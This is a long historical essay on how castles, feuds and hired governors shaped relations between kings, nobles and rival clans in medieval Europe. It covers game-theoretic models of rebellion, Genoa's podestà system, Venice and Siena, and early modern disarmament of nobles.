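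Cheating gives the king a larger share of a smaller total. Suppose the realm is worth 100, the king's share is 40 per cent, and he seizes another 10 per cent of the realm from one baron. He now gets half of what remains, so he loses by cheating only if the baron's castle lets him withdraw more than 20, twice what the king took. The threshold is this high because the other barons bear part of the loss. One castle is therefore a weak restraint on a king who keeps only a small share of a large realm, unless other barons leave too.

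Desierto and Koyama's first result is that the king is more likely to honour the barons' shares when their castles protect them better. Castles matter so much in the model partly because cheating does no lasting damage to the king's reputation. Each rebellion ends within one period and does not change what the king can expect later. In reality, barons presumably remembered being cheated, which gave kings a further reason to honour the shares.

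Their second result, that valuable castles make barons readier to join without a fight, has a weaker proof. A baron who fights and loses joins on the same terms as one who never fought, so he loses nothing by fighting. He should join peacefully only if membership is worth more to him than his own estate. In the appendix, they argue that existing members' castles lower a newcomer's chance of beating the king. Under the model's assumptions, those castles raise it, because rebels who withdraw their castles leave the king with fewer resources for fighting. The conclusion may still hold if castles make the king keep his word, since his offers would then be worth more.

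Together, the two results give four kinds of realm. If castles are valuable enough, every baron joins and the king cheats none of them, so the realm is large and free of rebellion. If castles are worth little, some barons stay out and some members rebel. At values in between, the realm may be large with some rebellion, or small with none.

### Castles and kings in England and France

Strong medieval kings left most castles in private hands. Philip Augustus, who ruled France from 1180 to 1223, conquered Normandy and then granted many of its castles to his vassals. He could demand these castles back when he needed them, a right historians call rendability. Henry II of England took castles from some rebels but never tried to own most of the castles in his kingdom. In Cappelen and Hariri's data for England, France and Castile, the royal share shows no general rise between 1088 and 1500. This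 fits the model, but Desierto and Koyama also give a simpler reason: no king could afford to maintain and garrison most of the castles in his realm.

They also point out that England had 225 baronial castles and 49 royal ones in 1154, and argue that castles had helped the Normans control a large country. But the castles had not prevented a long civil war between King Stephen and his cousin Matilda, which ended in 1153.

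In 1215 barons rebelled against King John and made him accept Magna Carta, which limited his power over them. Desierto, Koyama and Jacob Hall found that a baron was more likely to join the revolt if rebels in his family network held more castles. In their abstract, reproduced in Legal History Blog's *Desierto et al. on the Political Economy of Magna Carta* (2024), they argue that such a settlement is more likely when the king extracts large rents, the barons' own rents are fairly equal, and the barons hold a lot that he cannot seize. This is good evidence that castles helped barons rebel and win concessions, but it does not show that castles made rebellion rarer. Desierto and Koyama reply that castles can both help barons rebel and make rebellion rarer, since a king who faces strong barons will provoke them less often.

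The arrival of effective cannon is a better test, because it made castles less useful. If castles had been restraining kings, rebellions should then have become more common. England did have many between 1450 and 1500, including the Wars of the Roses, in which Henry VII won the throne in 1485 without a siege. Desierto and Koyama count 20 pitched battles among the 54 engagements of that conflict, compared with only 3 among the 60 of the First Barons' War of 1215–1217.

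Cannon may have prolonged the Wars of the Roses, but they are a poor explanation of the outbreak. The first English castle to fall to cannon was Bamburgh, in 1464, nine years after the wars began. At the start of the wars, the government ordered a survey of castles to make sure they were in good repair, so it still expected castles to matter.

In France the king controlled most of the artillery. When a league of princes rebelled in 1465, Louis XI had a train of guns that needed 1,200 horses, and he took the castle of Gannat in one day. The French crown emerged from the revolts of the late fifteenth century much stronger than the English crown. Weaker castles led to instability where many lords had cannon, but strengthened the king where he had most of the cannon. The model cannot explain this difference because it does not include a weapon that one side can monopolise.

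### The rules of a feud

The model also has no fighting between barons, although lords spent much of their time at war with one another. In the German lands, where the emperor had little power to stop them, they often fought feuds (*Fehden*), private wars with their own rules.

In *The Noble Feud in the Later Middle Ages*, Kaminsky (2002) draws these rules mainly from French customary law and notes that accounts of the German rules differ little. He distinguishes the feud from the vendetta, which ended only when one side was dead or had accepted money. A feud concerned a disputed right, such as a claim to land, and ended when the attacker got what he wanted or gave up.

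A lord with a grievance first had to try to settle it peacefully. If he failed, he sent his opponent a letter of challenge declaring that the opponent had violated his rights. Under the French customs he then had to wait forty days before attacking, though his opponent could attack him at once. The delay gave both sides' relatives and allies time to prepare. A man on the defending side could stay out of the feud by swearing before the local lord that he had never agreed to the alleged wrong and would not help. The lord then had to guarantee his safety. Clergy, women, children, hospital patients and men away on crusade were exempt.

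The attacker could damage his enemy's property until the enemy was willing to make terms. The rules forbade him to kill people, wreck his enemy's house or destroy trees and vines. In practice, feuding lords burned villages, drove off cattle and held peasants for ransom. The two leaders could make peace at any time, and their agreement bound every follower who did not openly reject it. The former enemies ate and drank together, returned the letters of challenge and renounced all claims arising from the war. Nobody could go to court afterwards over anything done in the feud.

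Lords often broke these rules, and Kaminsky thinks they may have ignored some or all of them in most wars. Kings struggled to stop feuds altogether. Philip IV of France banned them in 1311, but after revolts in 1314 and 1315 his successor had to recognise the customary right of war in several regions. Feuding was a crime in England, but gentry who took part usually escaped punishment. The Folvilles, a Leicestershire gang that included country gentry, were still free after sixteen years of recorded robbery, extortion and murder.

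Zmora argues that feuding nobles showed what restraint they did because they knew one another. They were often neighbours or relatives, and each depended on the good opinion of the rest. Carroll's *Review of Hillay Zmora, 'The Feud in Early Modern Germany'* (2012) gives Zmora's phrase for this, "inimical intimacy". A noble who attacked without a challenge or a plausible claim risked his reputation, so the rules were partly a self-enforcing agreement. They protected peasants much less, because a noble's standing depended little on what peasants thought of him.

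Nobles also formed associations, partly to settle disputes among themselves. The Swabian League, an alliance in southern Germany, kept violence down among its members while feuding with outsiders. Such an association comes closer to a ruling oligarchy than separate lords do, but only in how its members treat one another.

### What feuds cost

Zmora studied 278 feuds in Franconia, a region that now lies mostly in northern Bavaria. Most took place between 1460 and 1520, roughly four a year. In *State and nobility in early modern Germany*, Zmora (1998) finds that feuding nobles tended to come from the wealthier families, and rejects the old idea that they were bandits from a declining class. Zmora traces their feuds to princes who were building states and to nobles competing for rank. Feuds between nobles and princes mattered as much as those between nobles, and they peaked in the early sixteenth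 century, after the 1495 ban on feuding. Carroll asks who compiled the records and what they counted as a feud. This matters because the German historian Christine Reinle has found, in scattered sources, many peasant feuds that earlier definitions left out.

Zmora also thinks that killings were rare and usually not planned. Sharp (2022), in *Wars, Feuds, and Enmities*, treats this view as typical of a field that has made the feud look too orderly. Sharp used damage registers from the Regnitzland, the area around the town of Hof. The registers date from 1384 to 1402 and cover raids by at most about 500 men in total.

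| Recorded in the Regnitzland registers | Total |
|---|---|
| Villages burnt | 27 |
| Cattle taken | 589 |
| Horses taken | 324 |
| People ransomed | 32 |
| People killed | 19, and an unstated number in one village |
| Value of all damage | 41,008 florins |

The damage came to more than twice the yearly income of the burgraves of Drachenfels, a wealthy noble family. One register also refers to many killings but gives no number. The district had at least nine full-scale feuds in about twenty years, so villages had little time to rebuild.

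Other districts suffered more. In the Sintfeld, near Paderborn, people abandoned 40 of 41 settlements within about thirty years of repeated raiding. Along the upper Leine, south of Göttingen, at least 60 per cent of the farmland went out of use in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. Plague also emptied many German villages in this period, so feuds cannot account for all these losses. But people at the time also blamed the raids. In 1411 an official of the Teutonic Knights in Westphalia wrote that he could not raise even 500 florins in tax, because the land was never without war.

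A feud on the Leine shows how one family's change of alliance could bring war to a whole district. After losing a fight with the town of Göttingen, the lords of Bodenhausen accepted the archbishop of Mainz as their overlord in return for his help. This gave the archbishop a new foothold in the area, which threatened the local duke, his vassals and the town. They joined forces against him, and from 1400 to 1403 they took castles and destroyed nearly all the villages south of Göttingen that belonged to the archbishop or the Bodenhausens.

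### Order for lords and disorder for villages

Otto Brunner, an Austrian historian who supported the Nazis, transformed the study of feuds with a book published in 1939. He argued that feuds, which earlier historians had dismissed as robbery, were a lawful way for lords to defend their rights when there was no sovereign state, and that order depended on them. Gadi Algazi replied in 1996 that the lords were running something like a protection racket. Each lord claimed to protect his peasants, but the danger came from other lords who made the same claim. On this view, even a feud that ruined one lord helped lords as a class, because it kept peasants in need of protection.

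Zmora notes that other historians have found serious problems in Algazi's account, and Carroll considers its evidence weak. Sharp's registers still support part of it, since they show that peasants bore most of the damage, but they do not establish that lords intended to keep peasants subordinate. The desire for plunder and the wish to force an opponent to settle are enough to explain the raids.

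Some of the evidence that armed lords made kingdoms more stable measures only the security of kings. Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy* describes a study by Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney, who compared how long rulers in Europe and the Middle East stayed on the throne. They found that European politics became more stable after 1100, and credited feudal institutions. But a king's long reign does not mean that his subjects lived in peace. In ACOUP, Devereaux gives the example of a peasant outside the castle at Mouzeuil, in western France, in the early eleventh century. Four lords held the castle in turn within about two decades, some of them at war with one another, and each war probably brought soldiers onto the peasant's fields.

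Both views are partly right. Castles gave barons a defence against the king, which could make a large kingdom easier to hold together. The customs of the feud made it easier for nobles to fight without destroying one another. Neither castles nor customs stopped lords from attacking their neighbours' villages, and a castle made such attacks safer because the attacker had somewhere to retreat. Private arms protected lords more from the king than from one another, and they gave peasants little security against either.

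### Poverty or weapons

Even a peace that holds can take time away from work and leisure if it depends on private force. *Organizing Violence* (Bates, Greif and Singh 2002) models two neighbours with no state above them. Each divides his time between work, military training and leisure. Training helps him raid the other's output and defend his own. For simplicity, the model assumes that neither can destroy the other or bring in allies.

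If two neighbours meet only once, both will stay unarmed only if an extra hour of work brings in at least as much as a first hour of training for a raid on an undefended neighbour. This condition is harder to meet when the neighbour is richer. Suppose an extra hour of work yields one bushel of grain, and an hour of training lets a man carry off 2 per cent of his neighbour's harvest. The training then brings in 0.8 of a bushel if the neighbour has 40 bushels, which is less than work would, but two bushels if he has 100.

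Neighbours who expect to deal with each other for years may refrain from raiding, because a raid would start lasting hostilities. But both must care enough about the future, and greater wealth again makes raiding more tempting. If the threat of lasting hostilities is not enough, they can still keep the peace by staying unarmed and producing too little to be worth robbing, or by spending time on weapons and producing more because they can defend it. Arming can leave both better off than staying unarmed and poor, even though weapons produce nothing. Either way, they are poorer than they would be if they could trust each other without arms.

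Thirteenth-century England fits this pattern. Rising demand for wool made land more valuable, and magnates spent part of their new wealth on armed followers, both to defend their estates and to enlarge them. Bates and colleagues find something similar among the Kikuyu of twentieth-century Kenya, where land near Nairobi or suitable for coffee rose sharply in value. Families first disputed it in court, and some later disputes ended in killings. The German evidence suggests total losses could be larger than in the model, which includes the time spent on weapons but not burnt villages or abandoned fields.

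In the reign of Richard II, from 1377 to 1399, the English Parliament repeatedly asked for restrictions on companies of armed retainers, even though the magnates who kept such companies dominated it. A lord who dismissed his men while his neighbours kept theirs would have been open to attack, so the magnates needed someone to restrain them all. Bates and colleagues add such a specialist in violence in the second part of their model, and show that the specialist will protect property rather than seize it if the payment is right. The English lords turned to the Crown, while the warring clans of Genoa hired an outsider.

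## Genoa, Venice and Siena: balanced clans and a hired governor, 1099–1400

In the eleventh century, Genoa was a small port in north-western Italy that formally belonged to the Holy Roman Empire. The empire was fighting a civil war in Germany and gave the Genoese no naval or military help. Shortly after 1096 they founded a commune, a voluntary association that members joined by oath for a limited time, and elected consuls to lead it. The harshest penalty for a member who refused to take part in its ventures was exclusion from the city's overseas trade.

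Two clans, the Maneciano and the Carmadino, had the money and fighting men the commune needed. Both descended from a viscount who governed the area in the tenth century, and each consisted of several families. The consuls could coordinate the clans but had no power to punish them. By Winters's tests, this put Genoa somewhere between a warring oligarchy and an armed ruling oligarchy.

Genoa's clans kept the peace from 1099 to 1154, fought two civil wars between 1164 and 1194, and then lived in relative order for more than a century under governors hired from outside. The economist Avner Greif, who co-wrote *Organizing Violence*, explains all three periods with one argument. In *Self-enforcing Political System and Economic Growth* (1997), he says that the Genoese founded the commune to gain from cooperation, but could cooperate only as far as the peace between the clans allowed. His later chapter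 *Building a State* sets out the full model.

### When an attack pays

The Genoese made money at sea from piracy and privileged trade. Rulers around the Mediterranean granted privileges, such as a quarter in a port or lower customs duties, to cities whose fleets they wanted as allies, or at least not as enemies. Winning privileges on a large scale took the resources of both clans. Winning them also reduced the opportunities for piracy, because a ruler who granted privileges expected the raids to stop.

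Greif's model has two clans that expect to deal with each other indefinitely. Each period runs in this order:

1. Both clans decide at the same moment whether to join in a pirate raid, which brings in money only if both take part.
2. They divide the income from piracy and from existing privileges, not necessarily equally.
3. One clan decides how many armed supporters to pay for, in full view of the other, and then whether to attack.
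4. If it has not attacked, the other clan makes the same two decisions.

Supporters stay until their clan's next turn to recruit, so the clan that moves first still faces the men its rival hired last time. If neither clan attacks, each keeps whatever it has not spent on arms, and a new period begins. An attack starts a war that is costly for both, and the better-armed clan is more likely to win. The loser gets nothing, while the winner takes all future income from privileges but loses the gains from joint piracy because it has no partner.

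A clan has no reason to attack as long as

*d* × *P* ≥ *d* × *s* × *V* − (1 − *d*) × *c*

Here *P* is the clan's average income per period in peacetime, after paying for arms. *V* is the average income of a clan that controls the city alone, *s* is the chance of winning, and *c* is the cost of the war. The discount factor, *d*, measures how much the clan cares about the future. If *d* is 0.9, a coin next period is worth nine-tenths of a coin now, and a steady income of one coin per period is worth ten coins in total.

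The example below uses invented figures and simplifies the model. Each clan gets half the income, has an even chance of winning and spends 10 on arms. The winner faces no outside enemy, so it can stop paying for arms.

| One clan's income per period | Value of peace | Value of attacking, before the cost of war |
|---|---|---|
| 50 from privileges, 20 from joint piracy | 60 × 10 = 600 | Half of 100 × 10 = 500 |
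| 100 from privileges, none from piracy | 90 × 10 = 900 | Half of 200 × 10 = 1,000 |
| 100 from privileges, 20 from joint piracy | 110 × 10 = 1,100 | Half of 200 × 10 = 1,000 |

In the first case, peace is better even if war costs nothing. In the second, war pays if it costs less than 100. (Greif's condition counts the gains from one period later, which lowers the threshold to 90.)

In the third case, doubling the privileges adds as much to the value of peace as to the value of an attack, because the odds are even and the shares are equal. This helps to show that war becomes attractive in the second case because the clans have stopped earning money they could earn only together.

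Wealth alone can endanger peace when a clan's chance of winning is greater than its share of the income. Suppose one clan has a 55 per cent chance of winning but receives half the income. In the first case, attacking is worth 550 to it, less than the 600 from peace. In the third case, attacking is worth 1,100, the same as peace, even though the piracy continues. For very patient clans with no piracy and no outside enemy, Greif's condition reduces to one rule: peace is impossible if one clan can raise enough men to make its chance of winning greater than its share, however much the other spends.

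Giving the stronger clan a larger share may not prevent a fight, because that clan can spend the extra income on more men, which further raises its chance of winning. The weaker clan may also prefer to fight rather than accept so little. A Genoese clan could not easily propose giving up some privileges either, because ordinary citizens lived off the trade and would have sided with its rival.

Clans that foresaw this danger had a reason to keep the city poorer than it could be. At the number of privileges that maximises the clans' joint income, one more would leave their peacetime income unchanged, because it would bring in only as much as they lost in piracy. But it would make control of the city more valuable, so each clan would have to spend more on arms to deter the other. Each clan therefore does better by stopping earlier, when its share of the income from another privilege just covers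 the extra arms and its share of the lost piracy income.

### An armed peace, 1099–1154

The clans prepared for war while they were at peace. By 1143 they were building fortifications against each other, and they bought land for walled enclaves with defensive towers. They also gathered clients, who gave them military and political support in return for patronage.

Genoa's trade grew slowly. Caffaro, who wrote the city's annals, compared Genoa to a ship drifting without a navigator. Pisa, down the coast, did much better with at most 60 per cent of Genoa's population and no better location. By 1154 its merchants held privileges from Spain to Byzantium, including Egypt and North Africa. The Genoese had them only in the Crusader states, Sardinia, Barcelona, parts of Provence and perhaps Valencia. Greif attributes the difference to the Visconti, a clan of three families that held 65 per cent of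 Pisa's known leadership posts until 1153. They could enrich the city without worrying about how the money would affect a rival of equal strength.

The lists of consuls also fit the model. Ordinary Genoese wanted more trade and had a say in electing consuls, so Greif expects a clan to hold the office regularly only while it was willing to help win new privileges. Members of both clans served between 1102 and 1105, around the time the First Crusade was bringing Genoa privileges in the East. The Manecianos governed the Genoese ports and quarters there for the commune and gradually took them over, refusing to pay the annual lease.

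From then on, the Manecianos had little to gain from new privileges. They practically abandoned the consulate after 1122, and the Carmadinos became its leading clan. The most lucrative trade was with the East, where the Manecianos controlled Genoa's position. In the late 1140s, the city sent its forces to Spain instead of joining the Second Crusade, but it gained little without the Manecianos' support.

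This evidence has gaps. Even in their best years, the Manecianos held only 18 per cent of the consulships and the Carmadinos 13 per cent, so Greif has to infer that smaller clans in their networks filled some of the others. He also acknowledges that nobody knows whether the two clans joined forces in the pirate raids of the first years, although in the model the hope of future joint raids helps to keep the peace. The towers and the likely losses from a war might have been enough without that hope.

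### A common enemy, 1154–1164

In 1154 the emperor Frederick I, known as Barbarossa, crossed the Alps with a large army to restore imperial control over the cities of northern Italy. The following year he destroyed Tortona, a city north of Genoa, and the Genoese hurried to build walls. Members of both clans served together as consuls in 1154 for the first time in 49 years, and the two clans held nearly equal numbers of consulships until 1162.

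In those years Genoa won privileges in Spain, North Africa, Byzantium, Sicily and several French ports. Its long-distance trade stayed above the 1155 level for the next nine years and peaked at fourteen times that level, although these figures come from a single notary's register.

An eleventh-century chronicler in Milan had already remarked that his fellow citizens turned on each other whenever they lacked an outside enemy. Greif argues that a clan that seized Genoa would have had to face the emperor without the other clan's men, so control of the city was worth less. Suppose, in the second case in the table, that this danger takes away a fifth of what the winner could expect. An attack is then worth 800 before its cost, compared with 900 for peace. The emperor's threat therefore let the clans cooperate even in trade, which had nothing to do with defending the city.

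The effect depended on neither clan making a separate deal with Frederick. According to the annals, the consuls refused in 1155 to promise him "even the value of one mite" and fortified their castles, and he left Genoa alone.

The threat disappeared in 1164. Genoa had prepared the fleet it had promised for an imperial attack on Sicily, but the emperor never came. Civil war had resumed in Germany, and cities in northern Italy had formed a league against him. That same year, fighting broke out between the Genoese families that had been sharing the consulate. It lasted until 1169 and resumed in 1189. The victorious Manecianos controlled the consulate for most of the time in between.

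The clans could not return to the balance of the 1140s because ten years of expansion had made control of the city much more valuable. According to the annals, the cause of the fighting was the envy of men who wanted to be consuls. This fits Greif's explanation, since the office had become more valuable. But the end of the outside threat explains the date of the first war much better than the date of the second.

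### The podestà

In 1194 the emperor Henry VI, Frederick's son, demanded Genoese ships for his own invasion of Sicily. If the city refused, it would probably lose the privileges he had promised it in Sicily, possibly to Pisa. The Carmadinos would not cooperate on the old terms, so they withdrew from the commune and threatened to set up a rival one.

The emperor's agent then proposed that Genoa accept a podestà (literally "power"), a governor from outside the city. The Manecianos, who dominated the consulate, agreed, and both clans joined the invasion. When the podestà died during the campaign, the Genoese chose another without consulting Henry. He threatened to treat them as rebels, but they kept choosing their podestàs themselves. Greif thinks the change took a century because the Genoese first had to learn from experience and their quarrels had to become more damaging.

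Historians have long disagreed about how a podestà kept the peace. Greif argues that he was weaker than either clan but strong enough to tip the balance between them. Vito Vitale saw the podestà as a professional administrator who also reduced competition for the consulship, while Jacques Heers credited the podestà's soldiers. Greif finds both explanations incomplete. If the clans needed only a good administrator and the gains from cooperation, they should have been able to keep the peace under the consuls. It is also hard to see why a podestà strong enough to defeat the clans did not make himself dictator.

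Suppose each of two clans has 100 men and the podestà has 40. He cannot defeat either clan on his own, but a clan that attacks the other will face 140 men if he joins the defence. The defenders have a reason to fight because he will not help them otherwise, and he has a reason to help because he will lose his salary if one clan takes over the city.

The attacking clan might offer to reward the governor for changing sides, but after winning it has no reason to pay him more than he could expect to gain by fighting it for control of the city. Let *W* be his salary, *q* the chance that he and the defenders win together, *R* the value to him of ruling Genoa, *p* his chance of defeating the victorious clan alone, and *c* his cost of fighting. The clan will pay him at most *p* × *R* − *c*, so he stays loyal if *q* × *W* − *c* is at least that much and at least zero.

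Suppose that ruling Genoa is worth 1,000 to the governor, fighting costs him 80, and he has a 10 per cent chance of defeating the victorious clan. The clan would then pay him at most 20 to avoid a fight. If his salary is 200 and he and the defenders have a 60 per cent chance of winning, defending the city is worth 40 to him, so he stays loyal. If he had enough soldiers for a 30 per cent chance against the victor, the clan would have to pay him 220. He would join the attack, because loyalty is worth only 120 even if he and the defenders are certain to win. Any outside enforcer, human or AI, therefore needs enough force to change the result of a fight but not enough to win one alone.

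Paying the bribe in advance would not help the attacker much, because the podestà could take the money and still defend the other clan. A marriage or a shared business would tie him more firmly to a clan, which is why the Genoese isolated him so strictly. Neither he nor his close relatives could marry, buy property, do business or even socialise in the city. Each clan controlled its own part of town, so he moved from quarter to quarter until the Genoese built him an official residence.

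The podestà usually served for one year. A council with members from every district chose him under the supervision of his predecessor, which made it hard for one clan to control the choice. The commune paid him generously, and he brought his own judges and a modest force of soldiers. When his term ended, he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct and fined him for any breach of the rules. Then he and his soldiers had to leave and stay away for several years.

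The Genoese refined these rules as they found weaknesses in them. From 1196, eight officials, one from each district, shared the administration, and very few of them came from the main families that had fought the civil wars. The citizens' assembly had to approve major decisions. In 1229 the city codified its laws, which limited the podestà's discretion and made it harder for clans to win clients by doing them favours in court.

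Reputation helped too. Many Italian cities hired podestàs, so a man who did well in Genoa could hope for a post elsewhere, and the Genoese had to pay what they promised if they wanted good candidates. Officials read the contract aloud before the assembly of the podestà's home city. That city could also press Genoa through a custom Greif describes in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*. If a Genoese broke a contract and the Genoese court refused compensation, the other city's court could seize the goods of any Genoese merchant within its reach.

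*The Golden Age of Mercenaries* suggests another reason to prefer a stranger. It is about Italian rulers who replaced citizen soldiers with foreign mercenaries, despite warnings from the classical writers they admired. Citizens know how their city works and may have plans for it, so they have more to gain from taking power than foreigners who will soon move on.

Being an outsider did not by itself stop a podestà from seizing power. Ezzelino da Romano, a lord with his own lands and soldiers in north-eastern Italy, first became podestà of Verona in 1226 and later ruled it and several neighbouring cities until his death in 1259. In Genoa, no podestà ever tried to seize power.

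### Why the balance failed

In 1195 Genoa was at peace for the first time in many years. Its long-distance trade grew by at least 6 per cent a year between 1191 and 1214, up from 3 per cent between 1160 and 1191, and by 1314 it was more than 46 times its 1160 level. The population more than tripled between 1200 and 1300. Any lasting peace would probably have brought some of this growth, since the fastest growth began just as a civil war ended. But under the consuls the Genoese had not sustained peace and rapid growth together for more than ten years.

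The podestà stopped the clans from fighting, but they still had good reasons to stay armed. His force was small, so it could decide a fight only if the clans were about equally strong. Each clan kept fortifying its houses and recruiting clients, because it would be in danger if it fell behind and might be able to take over if it pulled ahead. As the city grew richer, the prize for a successful revolt grew, but the punishment for a failed one did not.

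The podestà also did not end the feuds that the civil wars had started. Clans asked the pope for permission to build family churches because the public ones had become too dangerous, and some killings took place inside churches. People also did business in private. One notary, working between 1155 and 1164, wrote 88 per cent of his overseas contracts in public places such as markets and churches, while another, in 1186, wrote 90 per cent of his in private places, mainly merchants' homes. Families from different clans therefore had fewer chances to form the ties that might have made them less hostile.

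The number of armed groups also grew. Overseas trade was open to every resident, and the clans were spending money on their clients, so new families became rich enough to organise armed factions. Families also joined in *alberghi*, alliances whose members signed a contract and adopted a common surname. By the fifteenth century about thirty *alberghi* dominated the city. A podestà with a small force could decide a contest between two equal clans, but he had much less influence when several factions could combine against one.

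In 1311 the Genoese submitted to the king of Germany, hoping a strong ruler would restore order, and they later tried one of their own, called a doge. The podestà system of hired governors broke down after 1339. Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars in the next two hundred years and lost a war to Venice in 1381.

That defeat led some of the rich to protect their wealth differently. The city could not repay its debts, so it gave its creditors the right to collect certain taxes, and they organised themselves as the Bank of San Giorgio. Machiavelli later wrote that whoever took control of Genoa had to respect the bank's rights because it had arms, money and influence. The factions kept fighting over the government, but the winners left the creditors' property alone.

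### Pisa, Venice and Siena

Pisa introduced a podestà in 1190, a few years before Genoa, but used the office very differently. The first podestà was the Count of Gherardesca, who served on behalf of Henry VI. By 1199 the Visconti had regained control of the city and with it the choice of podestà. The Pisans appointed outsiders only after a war between the two families in 1237. Until then, the podestà represented the power of one group over the others and gave its rivals no protection. In *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, Greif uses Pisa and Genoa to argue that the same formal office can belong to quite different systems.

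The leading families of Venice and Siena gave up more of their private force than Genoa's did, which, in Winters's account, made lateral threats less serious.

In Venice, a Great Council of patricians filled most of the important offices, and after 1297 membership became largely hereditary. The doge held office for life but swore an oath that limited his powers. From 1268 the Venetians chose him by a mixture of lots and votes. They drew thirty council members by lot, then reduced them to nine by a second draw. The nine chose forty, a draw reduced the forty to twelve, and so on until a group of forty-one elected the doge. A family that wanted to bribe or threaten the electors could not know in advance who they would be.

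In *Constraining Elites*, Smith and Al-Bawwab (2016) argue that Venice's dispersed powers, complicated elections, term limits and oaths were self-enforcing because patricians had incentives to monitor and restrain one another.

Two plots support this view. In 1310 a group of nobles led by Baiamonte Tiepolo tried to seize the government by force and failed. The patricians responded by creating the Council of Ten, whose members served for one year, to guard against further conspiracies. In 1355 the Ten had the doge, Marino Faliero, beheaded for plotting to make himself a prince. Genoa's consuls had never been able to punish a leading clan in this way. Venice had an advantage, however, because it stood in a lagoon and few of its great families had castles in the countryside where they could gather soldiers or take refuge.

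Siena's great families, such as the Tolomei and the Salimbeni, were landowners and bankers who had long feuded. From 1287 to 1355, a committee called the Nine governed the city. Its members served for two months and then had to wait twenty months before serving again, so they rotated much faster than the Roman consuls. The law barred the most powerful noble families from the committee, but their members held other important posts and spoke in the city's councils. Siena also hired its podestà from outside. The nobles went on feuding, so they had disarmed less completely than the Venetians, but the government lasted 68 years.

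The fall of the Nine in Siena shows how much an outside power's effect depends on whether local rivals can ally with it. Fear of Frederick Barbarossa had united Genoa's clans. When the emperor Charles IV visited Siena in 1355, nobles and poorer citizens who resented the Nine saw a chance to win his support, and they overthrew the government together.

### Did oligarchic republics fight one another?

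Cities with governments like Venice's may also have been less likely to attack each other. Weart (1994), in *Peace among Democratic and Oligarchic Republics*, listed nearly all significant military confrontations between republics from ancient Greece to the 1990s and found about forty, roughly half of which involved serious combat. He defined oligarchic republics as those in which the people in power have equal rights but deny them to other important groups.

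By this definition, oligarchic republics often fought democracies but hardly ever fought each other. Weart thinks this is because leaders who were used to negotiating with fellow citizens as equals treated foreign leaders the same way, as long as they saw them as equals too. In *Never at War* (1998), he accepted only one clear case of war between oligarchic republics, a battle between the Swiss cantons of Bern and Lucerne in 1656.

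Genoa's wars against Pisa and Venice look like counterexamples, but Weart can exclude many wars of this kind because he puts places without an effective central authority in a separate category. It includes medieval Italian cities where powerful families fought in the streets and lived in fortified towers. The category fits Genoa well during its civil wars, but is less convincing for the thirteenth century, when the city had a working government under the podestàs and defeated Pisa.

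Critics have raised similar doubts about the ancient cases. Weart leaves out Rome's wars with Carthage because he considers the evidence about Carthage's government too poor. Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, called this exclusion largely arbitrary, since many classicists regard both states as oligarchic republics. Other critics point to the repeated wars between Sparta and Argos, though Weart classifies Argos as a democracy. Weart also did no statistical test, so it is hard to know how many such wars to expect by chance. Oligarchic republics may well have fought each other less often than other states did, but his finding that they almost never did depends heavily on how he classifies the doubtful cases.

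Even if he is right, his finding is about states, where members of a governing group decide together whether to go to war. It is weak evidence about individuals or families with soldiers of their own. Genoa's two clans shared the consulate as equals for ten years, but they were at war within months of learning that the emperor was not coming.

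## How states disarmed the rich, 1495 to the present

Genoa's hired governor could keep two clans from fighting while they were about equally strong, but he never disarmed them. Between about 1500 and 1700, kings and princes in much of western Europe did disarm their richest subjects. Most great families kept their estates, and many grew richer, but they lost the private soldiers and working castles that had defended their land.

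Winters describes how, over several centuries, oligarchs submitted to the law as states came to guarantee their property. He calls this the most important transformation in the history of oligarchy. A lord who had once owned land because he could defend it now owned it because a court would send officers to remove anyone who took it.

### What a lord gained and risked by disarming

Suppose a lord has an estate worth 1,000. His guards cost 30 a year, and a neighbour still has a 2 per cent chance each year of seizing the estate, an average loss of 20. Staying armed costs him 50 a year on average. A king offers to protect him completely from his neighbours for a tax of 20 a year. The lord gains by accepting only if the chance that the king will take the estate is below 3 per cent a year.

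More generally, let *A* be the cost of the guards, *W* the value of the estate, *p* the yearly chance of losing it to a neighbour while armed, *T* the tax and *q* the yearly chance of losing it to the state once disarmed. Disarming pays when

*T* + *qW* < *A* + *pW*.

A lord has to worry about *q* as long as he is disarmed, because he cannot quickly rebuild his forces if a later king cheats him. Since the last lord with soldiers could rob the others, a ruler had to disarm them all at about the same time, and he needed enough force to compel those who refused. Some nobles accepted royal offices, army commissions or tax exemptions in return. Others disarmed because they had lost a war, so "exchange" describes the final arrangement better than the way rulers achieved it.

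### Bans, fines and demolitions

At an assembly in Worms in August 1495, King Maximilian I and the princes and cities of the Holy Roman Empire permanently outlawed feuds. Earlier bans had usually run for only a few years. Anyone who now attacked an opponent instead of suing him faced outlawry and a fine of 2,000 gold marks. The assembly also set up an Imperial Chamber Court where nobles could take their disputes.

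The court had judges but no troops, and the new tax meant to support it brought in little. Feuding in Franconia peaked after the ban, which princes with cannon eventually enforced. In 1522 Franz von Sickingen, a knight who had grown rich from feuds against cities such as Worms and Metz, attacked the archbishop of Trier. The following spring, the archbishop and two other princes besieged Sickingen's castle at Landstuhl and broke its walls with artillery. Sickingen died of his wounds. That summer the Swabian League destroyed 23 castles in and around Franconia. A few decades earlier, Commynes had marvelled that a man with a small castle could defy a whole city.

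In England, a statute of 1504 under Henry VII required lords to have the king's licence to keep armed retainers beyond their household staff, with a penalty of £5 a month for each unlicensed man. In 1507 a court found that Lord Burgavenny had illegally kept 471 men for thirty months. The fine came to £70,650, more than half the king's yearly revenue. Henry settled for a small part of it, in instalments, which left Burgavenny in his debt and anxious to please him. Henry had no standing army and still needed lords to bring men to his wars, so he did not try to abolish retinues. In 1569 two northern earls could still raise several thousand men against Elizabeth I, but their revolt collapsed within weeks.

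The sociologist Charles Tilly, in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, defines national states by their officials' control of the main means of violence in a territory. He describes four Tudor campaigns, in which the crown broke up the lords' bands of retainers, pulled down their fortresses, discouraged them from settling quarrels by force and weakened their hold over their tenants. He also compares early states to protection rackets, which charge people for safety from dangers that the racketeers create. A disarmed lord had good reason to fear this kind of extortion, and *q* measures that danger.

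The French monarchy demolished castles on a larger scale. Louis XIII announced in 1626 that he would pull down fortresses in the interior, but according to Desierto and Koyama he did so in earnest only after defeating the French Protestants in 1629. Even so, the prince of Condé and other magnates led armies against the government during the Fronde, a series of uprisings between 1648 and 1653. Their successors under Louis XIV still commanded regiments, but as officers whom the king appointed and could dismiss.

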